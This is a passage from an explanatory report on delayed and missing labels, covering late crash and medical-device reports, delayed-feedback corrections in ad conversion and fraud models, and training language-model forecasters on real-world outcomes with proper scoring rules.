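By June 30 the record is complete and shows a steady 20 crashes a month, yet the nowcast rises to six times the true number. The error arises because the chain ladder treats the effect of a single repair as a regular pattern of crash reports arriving over five months. The ten late reports for May arrived after one month, those for April after two, and so on back to January. For the months that have had at least one extra month for reports to arrive, the combined count rose from 50 to 60 during the first extra month, a factor of 1.2. The factors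 for the second to fifth extra months are 50/40, 40/30, 30/20 and 20/10. Multiplied together, the five factors give 6.

An analyst can correct this by leaving the batch out when estimating the delays, while still adding its reports to the months in which the crashes happened. Every factor is then 1, and the nowcast is 20 for each month. The analyst has to know which reports belonged to the batch. A cluster of old crashes with the same filing date is good evidence, and so is an unusual entry in the source field.

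On May 31, the analyst could not have made this correction. The record showed ten crashes a month with no sign of late reports, so the nowcast would also have been ten, half the true number. Prediction intervals based on past errors would not have revealed the problem, because the past errors were zero. A drop in crashes per mile at only one company could have raised suspicion, but NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order.

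Pooling all manufacturers would make a batch of late reports harder to notice. NHTSA expects about 3,704 initial reports a year on Level 2 systems, or about 309 a month, so a batch of 60 would raise one month's total by about a fifth. Pooling would also inflate the completion factors for manufacturers that report on time. Estimating delays separately for each large manufacturer avoids this, but smaller ones may have too few crashes for separate estimates.

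### Late reports about medical devices

Medical devices provide a much larger record of late filing. In the US, manufacturers generally have 30 days to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once they have information that reasonably suggests their device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again.

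In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues examined about 4.4 million reports that manufacturers filed between 2019 and 2022. Their cross-sectional study compared the date the manufacturer learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report.

| Time from the manufacturer's notice to the FDA's receipt | Share of reports |
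|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Dates missing or invalid | 15.5% |

At least 13.6% of the reports were late, or about 16% of those with usable dates. Two-thirds of the late reports arrived after more than six months, and more than half came from three manufacturers. This pattern suggests long-lasting problems at a few companies, such as those Tesla says it had, rather than busy offices missing deadlines by a week or two. It does not show whether anyone delayed on purpose.

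These figures leave out reports that never arrived and the time before the manufacturer heard of the event. Even without these, it would be badly wrong to assume that all reports reach the FDA within the legal limit. A delay model needs to use actual delays, estimated separately for the manufacturers with the worst records.

### Reasons to report late

Reporting crashes can harm a company by prompting an investigation. Crash reports filed under NHTSA's order led to an October 2024 investigation into Tesla collisions in poor visibility, described in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance software. A late report delays such an investigation, and some evidence from the crash may be gone by the time it starts.

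Late filing can also make a company's safety claims harder to check. Tesla's executives have promoted Full Self-Driving as far safer than human driving, and in one case as "10x safer". In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal called the analysis behind such claims weak and misleading. Tesla calculates these statistics from its own fleet data, so filing a crash report late with NHTSA would not improve them, but it would leave outsiders with fewer crashes to check them against. The senators also complained that Tesla regularly redacts the details of its crash reports as confidential, so the public may learn little even from a report filed on time.

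The evidence about Tesla's intentions is mixed. Tesla filed the late reports itself, and many arrived together, as they would if it had fixed a fault. A company that wanted to hide crashes permanently would probably not have searched its old data for them. But one repaired fault does not obviously explain the reports that arrived on a rolling basis, and Tesla had an interest in delay. The dates when Tesla first received notice of the crashes would be the best evidence, but the audit has not made them public.

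A company may report its worst crashes later than its minor ones for innocent reasons, so this pattern alone doesn't show deliberate delay. The senators point out that a crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, in which case the automated system receives nothing. Staff could then learn of severe crashes later, even if they report every crash promptly once they know about it. A better comparison would measure the delay from the date the company received notice, using only crashes for which that date is known.

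### What penalties and audits can do

Under the crash-reporting order, a company can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a cap of about $139.4 million for a related series of violations. A single report filed 180 days late could cost about $5 million. But the cap weakens the incentive to file on time when many reports are late. It equals the maximum fine for about 5,000 days of violation, or an average of 41 days for each of the 123 reports on the Tesla list. If all of those reports were violations and formed one related series, delays beyond that average would not increase the largest possible fine.

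Actual penalties can be far smaller than the maximum. Cruise had not given the agency certain details of the 2023 accident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. It agreed to pay $1.5 million, about 1% of the current maximum, according to Teslarati's *Cruise ordered to pay $1.5 million over crash response*. The settlement also required Cruise to submit a plan for meeting its reporting duties. The plan may improve the data more than the fine does, since it can prevent future omissions.

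Fines can also discourage reporting. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn from accidents and hold companies responsible for them. People who fear a fine have less reason to volunteer information, so Wei and Heim suggest that separate systems may be necessary. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers.

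The same tension exists within a mandatory system. Heavy fines for lateness could lead companies to withhold late reports entirely, and no delay model can recover reports that are never filed. For example, a company that discovers 50 old crashes it should have reported would admit to 50 late reports by filing them, but would pay nothing for staying silent unless somebody found out.

Audits reduce this temptation by making it riskier for companies not to report. NHTSA compares company reports with police reports, news articles and consumer complaints to see whether companies are reporting the crashes they should. Checks against other sources can also show how many events go unreported. Wei and Heim describe a study which estimated that 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife reached the Federal Aviation Administration's records. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten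 others contributed, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the total.

A regulator can also penalize a late report less if the company files it voluntarily than if an audit forces it to. A company that forgot to report 50 crashes would then have a reason to report them, and analysts could assign each crash to the month it happened.

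## Training a classifier before its labels are final

Much of the research on labels that arrive late comes from online advertising, where companies retrain their models daily or even hourly. Many advertisers pay only if a person who clicks on an ad then buys something, so the company that places the ads has to predict the conversion rate, the probability that a click leads to a purchase. The purchase may come minutes or weeks after the click. A simple training program labels each click as negative until a purchase is recorded, so a click that leads to a later purchase starts out as a false negative.

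Suppose 10% of clicks lead to a purchase, the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days, and the company trains its model on seven-day-old clicks. The share of purchases that have arrived by then is *F*(7) = 1 − *e*^(−7/10) = 0.503, so the observed rate is 10% × 0.503, or about 5%. A model trained on these labels would predict about half the true rate, and the company would bid too little for advertising space.

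### Chapelle's likelihood

An advertising company logs every click, so clicks with no purchase yet are right-censored rather than missing. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, therefore trained two models together, one to predict whether a click will ever lead to a purchase and one to predict how long the purchase will take.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a click with features *x*, such as the product and the type of user, eventually leads to a purchase. Let *λ* be 1 divided by the mean delay. A click whose purchase arrived after *d* days contributes this term to the likelihood:

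*p*(*x*) × *λe*^(−*λd*)

The first factor is the probability that the purchase comes at all, and the second is the probability density of a delay of *d* days. A click that is *e* days old and still has no purchase contributes:

1 − *p*(*x*) + *p*(*x*) × *e*^(−*λe*)

The *e* in the exponent is the click's age, and the base *e* is the mathematical constant. The term 1 − *p*(*x*) is the probability that the user will never buy, and the last term is the probability that the user will buy but take longer than *e* days. The log looks the same in both cases, so the formula adds the two probabilities. The usual term for a censored case, 1 − *F*(*e*), covers only the second possibility because it is based on the assumption that every event eventually arrives.

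Training finds the *p*(*x*) and *λ* that maximize the product of the terms for all clicks. If *λ* is known and all clicks have the same age and features, the best *p*(*x*) is the observed rate divided by *F*(*e*). In the example this is 5.03%/0.503 = 10%, the same result as multiplying by a completion factor. The likelihood extends this calculation to clicks with different ages and features, and *λ* can also depend on the features.

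The model also gives the probability *w* that a pending click will still lead to a purchase:

*w* = *p*(*x*)*e*^(−*λe*) / (1 − *p*(*x*) + *p*(*x*)*e*^(−*λe*))

In the example, *w* is 9.1% after one day, 5.2% after seven days and 0.6% after 30. A missing purchase is very weak evidence that a click from yesterday won't lead to one, but strong evidence for a click from last month.

Real delays rarely follow an exponential curve. They often have a 24-hour cycle because people shop at similar times each day. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) replaces the exponential with a flexible curve whose shape depends on the ad and the user. Their program calculates *w* for each pending click, refits both models with these values, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize.

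### How long to wait

The simplest alternative is a waiting window, in which the developer holds back each click for a fixed time and labels it negative if no purchase has arrived by then. A longer window produces fewer false negative labels but leaves the model more out of date.

Most studies measure this trade-off on a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo. It contains 15.6 million clicks over 60 days, of which 23% led to a purchase within 30 days. Li, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Follow the Prophet*, report how many of these purchases had arrived by a given time:

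| Waiting window | Purchases that have arrived |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 60% |
| 7 days | 80% |
| 14 days | 90% |
| 21 days | 95% |
| 30 days | 100% |

A 14-day window turns only a tenth of purchases into false negatives, but the model can't train on the last two weeks of data. That matters because advertisers constantly start new campaigns. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) reports that at Twitter, even a five-minute delay in updating a model could badly hurt its performance.

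However, updating a model on fresh labels can make it worse. In *Real Negatives Matter*, Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021) compared a model that was not updated during the test with one updated hourly on labels from a 15-minute window, which were never corrected. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative. On the Criteo data, the updates lowered the AUC from 0.8075 to 0.7989. On data from the shopping site Taobao, where more purchases arrive within 15 minutes, the updates raised it from 0.609 to 0.640.

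In tests on three datasets, Li, Pan and colleagues found that a carefully chosen window did better than every published correction they tried, and that only their own method improved on it. Their method trains a separate model for each window, so that every model has complete labels for what it predicts, such as whether a purchase will come within seven days. Another model then sets the weight of each prediction. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) also uses several models, training the early ones on fresh labels and the later ones on slow purchases.

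### Importance weights

Importance weighting keeps the fresh labels but changes how much each one counts in training. The weight is the probability of the label in the final data divided by its probability in the data so far:

weight of a positive = *p* / (*pF*) = 1/*F*

weight of a negative = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *pF*)

In the example, 50.3 of every 1,000 clicks have led to a purchase within seven days and 949.7 have not. Weighting the first group by 1.99 and the second by 0.948 turns these counts into 100 positives and 900 negatives, as in the final data.

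The developer doesn't know *p* or *F* in advance. Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, estimate the weights by pretending that an earlier date is the present:

1. Choose a past deadline, such as seven days ago, and set aside all later clicks.
2. Check whether each remaining click led to a purchase before the deadline, after it, or not at all.
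3. Using the clicks with a purchase, train a model to predict whether the purchase came before the deadline. Its prediction estimates *F*, which gives the weight for positives.
4. Using the clicks that had no purchase at the deadline, train a second model to predict which of them still have none today. Its prediction is the weight for negatives.
5. Apply both models to the current data, using each click's current age, and train the main classifier with the resulting weights.

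This method doesn't assume any particular curve, but it treats a click with no purchase by today as a final negative and assumes that delays have not changed since the deadline.

Yasui and colleagues trained on three weeks of Criteo data, tested on the following day, and repeated this for seven periods. They measured log loss, the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. The uncorrected model scored 0.4076, Chapelle's model 0.3989 and the weighted model 0.3928. The weighted model took about 2 hours to train in total, compared with 140 for Chapelle's.

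They then ran a live test for 14 days on about a million ad impressions. The weighted model brought in 31% more purchases than an uncorrected one, but it also spent 28% more, so the cost per purchase hardly changed. The correction mainly stopped the company from underbidding. The live campaign counted purchases for a week after the click. In offline tests on two other campaigns, which counted them for only one or three days, the correction made no significant difference.

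### Entering each case twice

Ktena and colleagues trained a model to predict clicks on Twitter video ads without waiting for labels or modeling the delay. They added every ad shown to the training data immediately as a negative, then added it again as a positive if the user later clicked.

In the purchase example, this gives 1,000 negatives and, in time, 100 positives. The observed rate is *q* = 100/1,100 = 9.1%, and the true rate is *p* = *q*/(1 − *q*) = 10%. Alternatively, the developer can weight positives by 1 + *p* and negatives by (1 − *p*)(1 + *p*), using the model's current prediction for *p*. Ktena and colleagues tested such corrections on 668 million examples. In live use, revenue per thousand requests was 55% higher with a corrected model than with an uncorrected one.

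This approach enters only the positives twice, so products that people often buy take up too much of the training data. Gu and colleagues solved this by re-entering confirmed negatives as well. Each click enters once after a short window, with whatever label it has by then, and again when its final label is known. With a seven-day window, the 1,000 clicks in the example become 2,000 entries, of which 150.3 are positive (50.3 from the first round and 100 from the second). Weights of 1.33 for positives and 0.97 for negatives restore the true rate of 10%.

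On the Criteo data, this method had an AUC of 0.8394. The best method that re-entered only late purchases reached 0.8373, and a model trained on final labels reached 0.8429. In a live test at Alibaba, which owns Taobao, the conversion rate rose by 8.5% compared with a model that the company did not update continuously, so part of the gain probably came from fresher data.

### Correcting the labels themselves

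Importance weighting leaves false negatives labeled as negatives and compensates by counting other positives more. With exact weights, as in the example, the totals are correct, although *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) argues that this method biases the predictions. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) makes a narrower, more convincing objection. A new product may have many pending clicks and no confirmed purchases yet, so there are no similar positives to count more.

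Their solution is to change the label. A pending click counts as a fraction *w* of a positive and 1 − *w* of a negative, so its loss is:

−[*w* × ln *f*(*x*) + (1 − *w*) × ln(1 − *f*(*x*))]

Here *f*(*x*) is the classifier's prediction. In the example, *w* is 0.0523 after seven days, so the 949.7 pending clicks count as 49.7 positives. Adding the 50.3 confirmed purchases gives 100. Chapelle's model uses the same probability *w*, but Wang and colleagues estimate it without a delay curve. They train a model on clicks that were pending at a past deadline to predict which have since led to a purchase.

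On Criteo data, label correction raised the AUC of a standard neural network from 0.8208 to 0.8403, compared with 0.8441 for final labels. Across four types of network, it closed an average of 78% of the gap between uncorrected and final labels. A deadline about a week in the past worked best, because more of the late purchases were still missing with a more recent deadline and the training data were too old with an earlier one.

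The correction was less accurate for slow purchases. The model that estimates *w* had an AUC of 0.87 for the false negatives with the shortest delays and 0.78 for those with the longest. An uncorrected model is also most likely to get these slow cases wrong.

### The state of the method in 2026

Recent methods try to use late purchases without retraining the whole model. *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a late purchase would have changed the model's parameters and adjusts them directly.

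*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) starts from the relationship in the opening example, that the purchase rate after a short window equals the final rate multiplied by the share of purchases that have arrived by then. At the video company Kuaishou, clicks that are an hour old train the model of the final rate, and newly arrived purchases train only the model of the delays.

The delays of newly arrived purchases can be misleading if traffic has changed. Suppose half of all purchases come one day after the click and half come ten days after. Clicks from ten days ago will lead to 100 purchases in total, and yesterday's clicks will lead to 200 because traffic has doubled. Today, 50 purchases arrive from the older clicks and 100 from yesterday's, so two-thirds of purchases wrongly appear to come after one day. Delays look too short in a growing epidemic for the same reason. Li, Sha and colleagues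 correct for this by dividing the arrivals from clicks of each age by the total number of purchases they expect from those clicks. In the example, this gives 100/200 for one day and 50/100 for ten days, so the two delays are equally common.

They compared their method with earlier ones on the Criteo data, updating each model every hour and testing it on the next hour's clicks. The table shows some of the results.

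| Method | AUC | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected labels after one hour | 0.8353 | 0% |
| Chapelle | 0.8366 | 18% |
| Yasui and colleagues | 0.8378 | 34% |
| Li, Pan and colleagues | 0.8379 | 35% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.8388 | 48% |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.8392 | 53% |
| Ding and colleagues | 0.8394 | 56% |
| Li, Sha and colleagues | 0.8413 | 82% |
| Final labels | 0.8426 | 100% |

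The methods have improved steadily, but the whole gap is only 0.0073. The comparison also omits a plain waiting window of several days, which did well in the 2021 test, so it does not show how much the newer methods gain over waiting.

The live test is stronger evidence because Kuaishou's existing model already used a form of importance weighting. Over eight days on 10% of the traffic, the new method increased purchases by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%. The ratio of predicted to actual purchases improved from 0.961 to 0.990.

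Researchers are also moving beyond a single yes-or-no label. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) is about predicting the value of sales. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) deals with net conversions, where one delay follows another. If a buyer returns a product, for example, a confirmed positive becomes a negative.

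### Fraud labels take longer

Banks and online shops face the same choice between fresh and complete labels, but they wait longer for most labels. A common label for fraud is the chargeback, a refund the bank arranges after a cardholder disputes a payment. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that the cardholder first has to notice the payment and then file the dispute. This can take weeks, and a model trained before then may learn that a new kind of fraud is legitimate.

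Some labels come sooner because a bank blocks the card. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the time from a card's first fraud to its block in a working fraud detection system. Only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day, whereas 60% of purchases in the Criteo data came within a day. Most cards were blocked within a week to ten days, the waiting window most studies use.

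Banks get some information about a transaction before its final label. More than 90% of the defrauded accounts had another transaction within a day, so a bank can use later transactions to reassess an earlier one before any label arrives. Investigators also check a small number of alerts soon after the system raises them, which gives those transactions early labels. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes a strategy that trains on both these early labels and the slower ones for all other transactions.

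The quick labels can bias accuracy estimates because the system's own alerts determine which transactions investigators check. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this bias from the effect of delay alone. If the arrival of labels depends on neither the model nor the label, an accuracy estimate from the labeled cases is only out of date. Otherwise the estimate is biased, and waiting for more labels of the same kind won't fix it.

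### When delays depend on the features

A single correction for all cases fails if some types of case take longer to confirm than others. Suppose a cheap product and an expensive one both have a true purchase rate of 10%, with mean delays of 2 and 30 days. After seven days, the observed rates are 9.7% and 2.1%. If the two products get equal numbers of clicks, 59% of all purchases have arrived, and dividing both rates by 0.59 gives 16.5% and 3.5%. The average is now correct, but the model still predicts a purchase rate almost five times as high for the cheap product as for the expensive one.

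The delay model therefore needs to include the features that affect the delay. When Li, Sha and colleagues replaced a single delay curve with curves based on ten features, the AUC on their company's data rose from 0.9135 to 0.9185. Adding ten more features raised it by only another 0.0002. If they had used every feature, most groups would have contained a single click, which is not enough to estimate a delay.

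This limit is much tighter for official confirmations. Dividing PADI-web's 199 officially confirmed bird flu events among 20 countries and two kinds of bird would leave about five events per group. A developer with so little data would probably do better with Chapelle's simple curve and a few broad groups than with a neural network that estimates *w* for each case.

### When delays drift

Like completion factors, all these corrections assume that current delays resemble past ones. If purchases start to arrive sooner, the model will overestimate the final rate.

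Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions*, describe how this assumption fails at Alibaba. Taobao's 33 sales promotions in 2022 took up about half the year. During one sale, the company's model predicted only a third as many purchases as customers made. Much of this error came from a jump in the purchase rate, but the usual delay corrections could not reliably fix it because the delays were changing too.

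One solution is to find similar days in past promotions, whose labels are already complete, and train the model further on those. During a large sale in November 2022, this raised the conversion rate by 16%. The method works because promotions resemble each other and happen often, but a health ministry that changes its testing rules during an outbreak may have no comparable period to train on.

### When the tail is longer than the record

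Suppose a company has only seven days of records, and 5% of its clicks have led to a purchase so far. This figure fits a final rate of 10% with a mean delay of 10 days, but it also fits a final rate of 20% with a mean delay of 24 days. The timing of early purchases differs slightly between the two cases. Out of 1,000 clicks, about 30 would have led to a purchase after three and a half days in the first case and 27 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

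More clicks would help only if the delays followed an exponential curve. Badanidiyuru, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, found that delays often fit no standard curve, have long tails, and differ between advertisers. Using a past deadline doesn't help either, because a purchase that takes longer than the period the record covers will look like a negative in every part of it.

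Advertisers avoid this problem by setting an attribution window, such as 30 days, and not counting purchases made after it. Official confirmation has no such limit, since a bird flu outbreak still counts if it takes most of a year to reach the official database. A developer can set a cutoff anyway and train a model to predict whether confirmation will come within, say, 60 days. The labels are then final after 60 days, but a low prediction may only mean that the authority is slow.

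## Rewarding language models with real-world outcomes

Language models can also learn from labels that arrive late. The model gets a question, such as whether the Bureau of Labor Statistics will report inflation of at least 4.0% for March 2026. It reads some news, reasons in writing and states a probability. The question resolves later, when the source it names confirms the outcome, and a scoring rule turns the probability and the outcome into a reward. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning that earned high rewards.

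### How an outcome becomes a reward

Developers use proper scoring rules, which give the highest average reward to a model that states the true probability. If an event has probability *q* and the model states *p*, the expected Brier score is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the score is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Because training maximizes rewards, the reward is the negative of the Brier score. Another proper rule is the log score, the negative of the log loss from the advertising studies. It penalizes confident mistakes much more. A forecast of 0.999 for an event that doesn't happen receives a penalty of 6.9 under the log score and just under 1 under the Brier score.

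Most of this research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four attempts at one question give probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the true probability is 0.3.

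| Stated probability | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.08 |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| 0.6 | +0.14 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | +0.26 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

On average, training favors the two forecasts nearest to 30%, but in the 30% of cases where the event happens, it favors the worst of the four. A model therefore needs many questions to learn from outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists this noise among the main difficulties of training forecasters.

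Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured the effect of random outcomes on training, using school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One small model was rewarded for getting close to the true answer. Another was rewarded for getting close to a random outcome, which for a true answer of 40 was 100 with a probability of 40% and otherwise 0. After 512 examples, the first model got about 75% of the answers right and the second about 65%. A third model, rewarded only for correct formatting, got about 67.5%, so in this test training on random outcomes was worse than training with no information about the answers.

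Levy added a note in October 2026 that weakens this result. The experiment used the standard version of GRPO, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, show that this division can change the probability the model learns. Suppose the attempts cluster around a correct forecast of 30%. The rewards then vary more if the event happens than if it does not, in a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, and dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the influence of the outcomes where the event happened. In a large group, the formula by Ye and colleagues gives a new target of:

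(0.3/0.7) / (0.3/0.7 + 0.7/0.3) = 0.16

Training would therefore push a correct forecast of 30% down toward 16%. Subtracting the group average without dividing avoids this problem, and most newer forecasting work does this.

### Training on events that have already resolved

The simplest way to deal with slow outcomes is to use old ones. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), published in January, describes a method that works entirely offline:

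1. Freeze a collection of news articles at a past date and write a yes-or-no question about something that should resolve after that date.
2. Give a separate language model, the resolver, access to later articles and have it determine the answer. Discard the question if the resolver cannot do so with high confidence.
3. Show the model in training only the articles from before the date, and let it make four attempts at the question.
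4. Reward each attempt with the log score and update the model.

The resolver was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team did not train further and which had no access to the forecasts. The team trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, all after its original training data ended.

The team then tested it on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. Calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

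Some of this improvement may come from the model learning that most things people ask about don't happen. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the untrained model was hardly better than that. About 30% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions resolve as "yes". If the same was true of these 293, always answering 30% would have scored 0.21, enough to account for more than half of the gain. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage this strategy.

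Later work suggests that models learn more than this. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) tested five scoring rules as rewards for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Of the 965 test questions, 28.5% resolved as "yes", so always forecasting 28.5% would have earned a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model scored 0.186, and the version trained on the Brier score scored 0.165. That version also got better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, which a model can't do by learning an average. The version trained on the log score had the lowest calibration error.

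Offline training also makes large datasets possible. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) considered waiting for events too slow, so they used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions. Each question starts from an article that contains its answer, so none is left unresolved. However, this method selects for events that happened and that a newspaper reported. For example, the question of who will become prime minister of Ukraine by July 17 was written because an article reported that someone had taken the post. A model trained on such questions gets little practice in recognizing when an expected vote will not take place.

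### Storing attempts until the answer arrives

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system that trains a language model on questions whose outcomes are not yet known. The system collects about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500, spread roughly evenly across topics. At 20:00, the model searches the web and makes four attempts at each question, and the system stores every attempt in full. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the answers, fills in the rewards (the negative Brier score) and updates the model.

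Over five days, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time. Some websites had not yet published the result, and some events had been postponed or canceled. Han and colleagues dropped these questions, which would leave about 322 of 500 for training. They acknowledge that some answers could have become available later.

They trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They tested nine versions of each model, one from before training and one from each day, on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved, with gains on most topics. The trained models also did better on a separate daily benchmark with other kinds of questions, where some models beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

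This is good evidence that a model can learn from rewards that arrive a day late. It is less clear what the models learned, because their searches could find prediction-market prices and they may have improved by learning to look these up. The daily benchmark waits two days for answers instead of one, but it also excludes unresolved questions. If excluding these questions biases training, a test that excludes similar ones can make the model appear more skilled than it is.

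### How missing answers distort the probabilities

Suppose that 30 of 100 events happen. By the time the developer looks, 90% of the "yes" answers have arrived but only 50% of the "no" answers. The developer keeps 27 "yes" and 35 "no" questions, and 27/62 is 44%. In general, if the true share is *π* and the answers arrive in time with probability *a* for "yes" and *b* for "no", the share in the kept data is:

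*πa* / (*πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*)

Suppose the developer counts every missing confirmation as a "no", and the institution confirms 60% of real events in time. The data then contain 18 "yes" answers and 82 "no" answers, and 12 of the "no" answers are wrong.

| Treatment of missing answers | Yes | No | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for every answer | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Drop the question (90% of "yes" and 50% of "no" arrive) | 27 | 35 | 44% |
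| Count silence as "no" (60% of events confirmed) | 18 | 82 | 18% |

A proper scoring rule does not prevent this error, because it rewards the model for stating the frequency in the training data. Stating 44% when the true probability is 30% adds (0.44 − 0.30)², or about 0.02, to the expected Brier score. That is nearly as large as the whole improvement in Turtel and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules. If the test set has the same gaps, a model that correctly states 30% will score worse than one that states 44%.

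In the example where the developer drops questions, 38% of them are lost, close to the 35.65% in FutureWorld. But Han and colleagues report only the total, so readers can't tell whether "yes" answers were more likely to arrive than "no" answers. For many of their questions, there may be no difference. For example, one asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on a given day, and the same weather report settles it either way. A late report would reduce the number of weather questions without biasing the share of "yes" answers among them. Postponed votes are more worrying because leaders may postpone votes they expect to lose. Dropping those questions would then make votes look more likely to succeed than they are.

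A question about whether an event will happen by December 31 can resolve as "yes" on any day, but as "no" only once the year is over. If 30 of 100 such events happen at a steady pace through the year, 15 questions will have resolved by the end of June, all of them as "yes".

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found this effect on Metaculus. In August 2024, 35 of 2,018 resolved questions had scheduled resolution dates that were still in the future. Including these 35 questions (1.7% of the total) raised the frequency of "yes" answers at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points, which made well-calibrated forecasters appear to have underestimated the risks. Lehmann points out that models trained on such feedback could also become worse forecasters.

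### When the resolver is wrong

An automated resolver adds its own errors. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro to search for the answers to 1,499 questions, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. An expert then checked 100 of the answers, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four errors: one wrong "yes", one wrong "no", and two answers to questions that should have had none. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

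The resolver had the most trouble when official data was missing. Three of the 100 questions had no valid answer because their source had not published the figures, in one case due to the US government shutdown. The system identified only one of the three. Without the tiebreaker, it would have declared none of the 1,499 questions unanswerable, because Gemini tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source.

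Resolver errors shift the probabilities a model learns, especially for rare events. If a resolver gets 2% of answers wrong in each direction, an event with a true probability of 30% will appear to happen 30.8% of the time, and one with a true probability of 1% about 3% of the time. A model trained on these answers would roughly triple its estimate of the rare event. Turtel and colleagues argue in *Future-as-Label* that resolver errors only add noise, since the resolver never sees the forecasts. This does keep the model from learning to persuade the resolver, but it doesn't prevent the shift in probabilities.

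News reports also cause dating errors. Chandak and colleagues found that articles sometimes report an event late, so the answer may already have been public when the forecast was supposedly made. They checked the test questions for this problem by hand, but doing the same for the training questions would have cost too much.

### Repairs

The most direct fix is to keep unanswered questions pending. *When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (2026) describes a forecaster for numerical series that stores each forecast, together with the alternatives it considered, until the forecast period ends. FutureWorld could similarly recheck its missing answers every evening. This removes the bias once all the answers are in, but the newest training data still contain too many questions that resolve quickly. Waiting also doesn't help with events that organizers canceled or that no institution will ever confirm.

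The developer can also weight each question by the inverse of its chance of having resolved. In the example, each "yes" question counts 1/0.9 times and each "no" question 1/0.5 times, which restores the original counts of 30 and 70. With GRPO, the developer would multiply the advantages of all attempts at a question by that question's weight.

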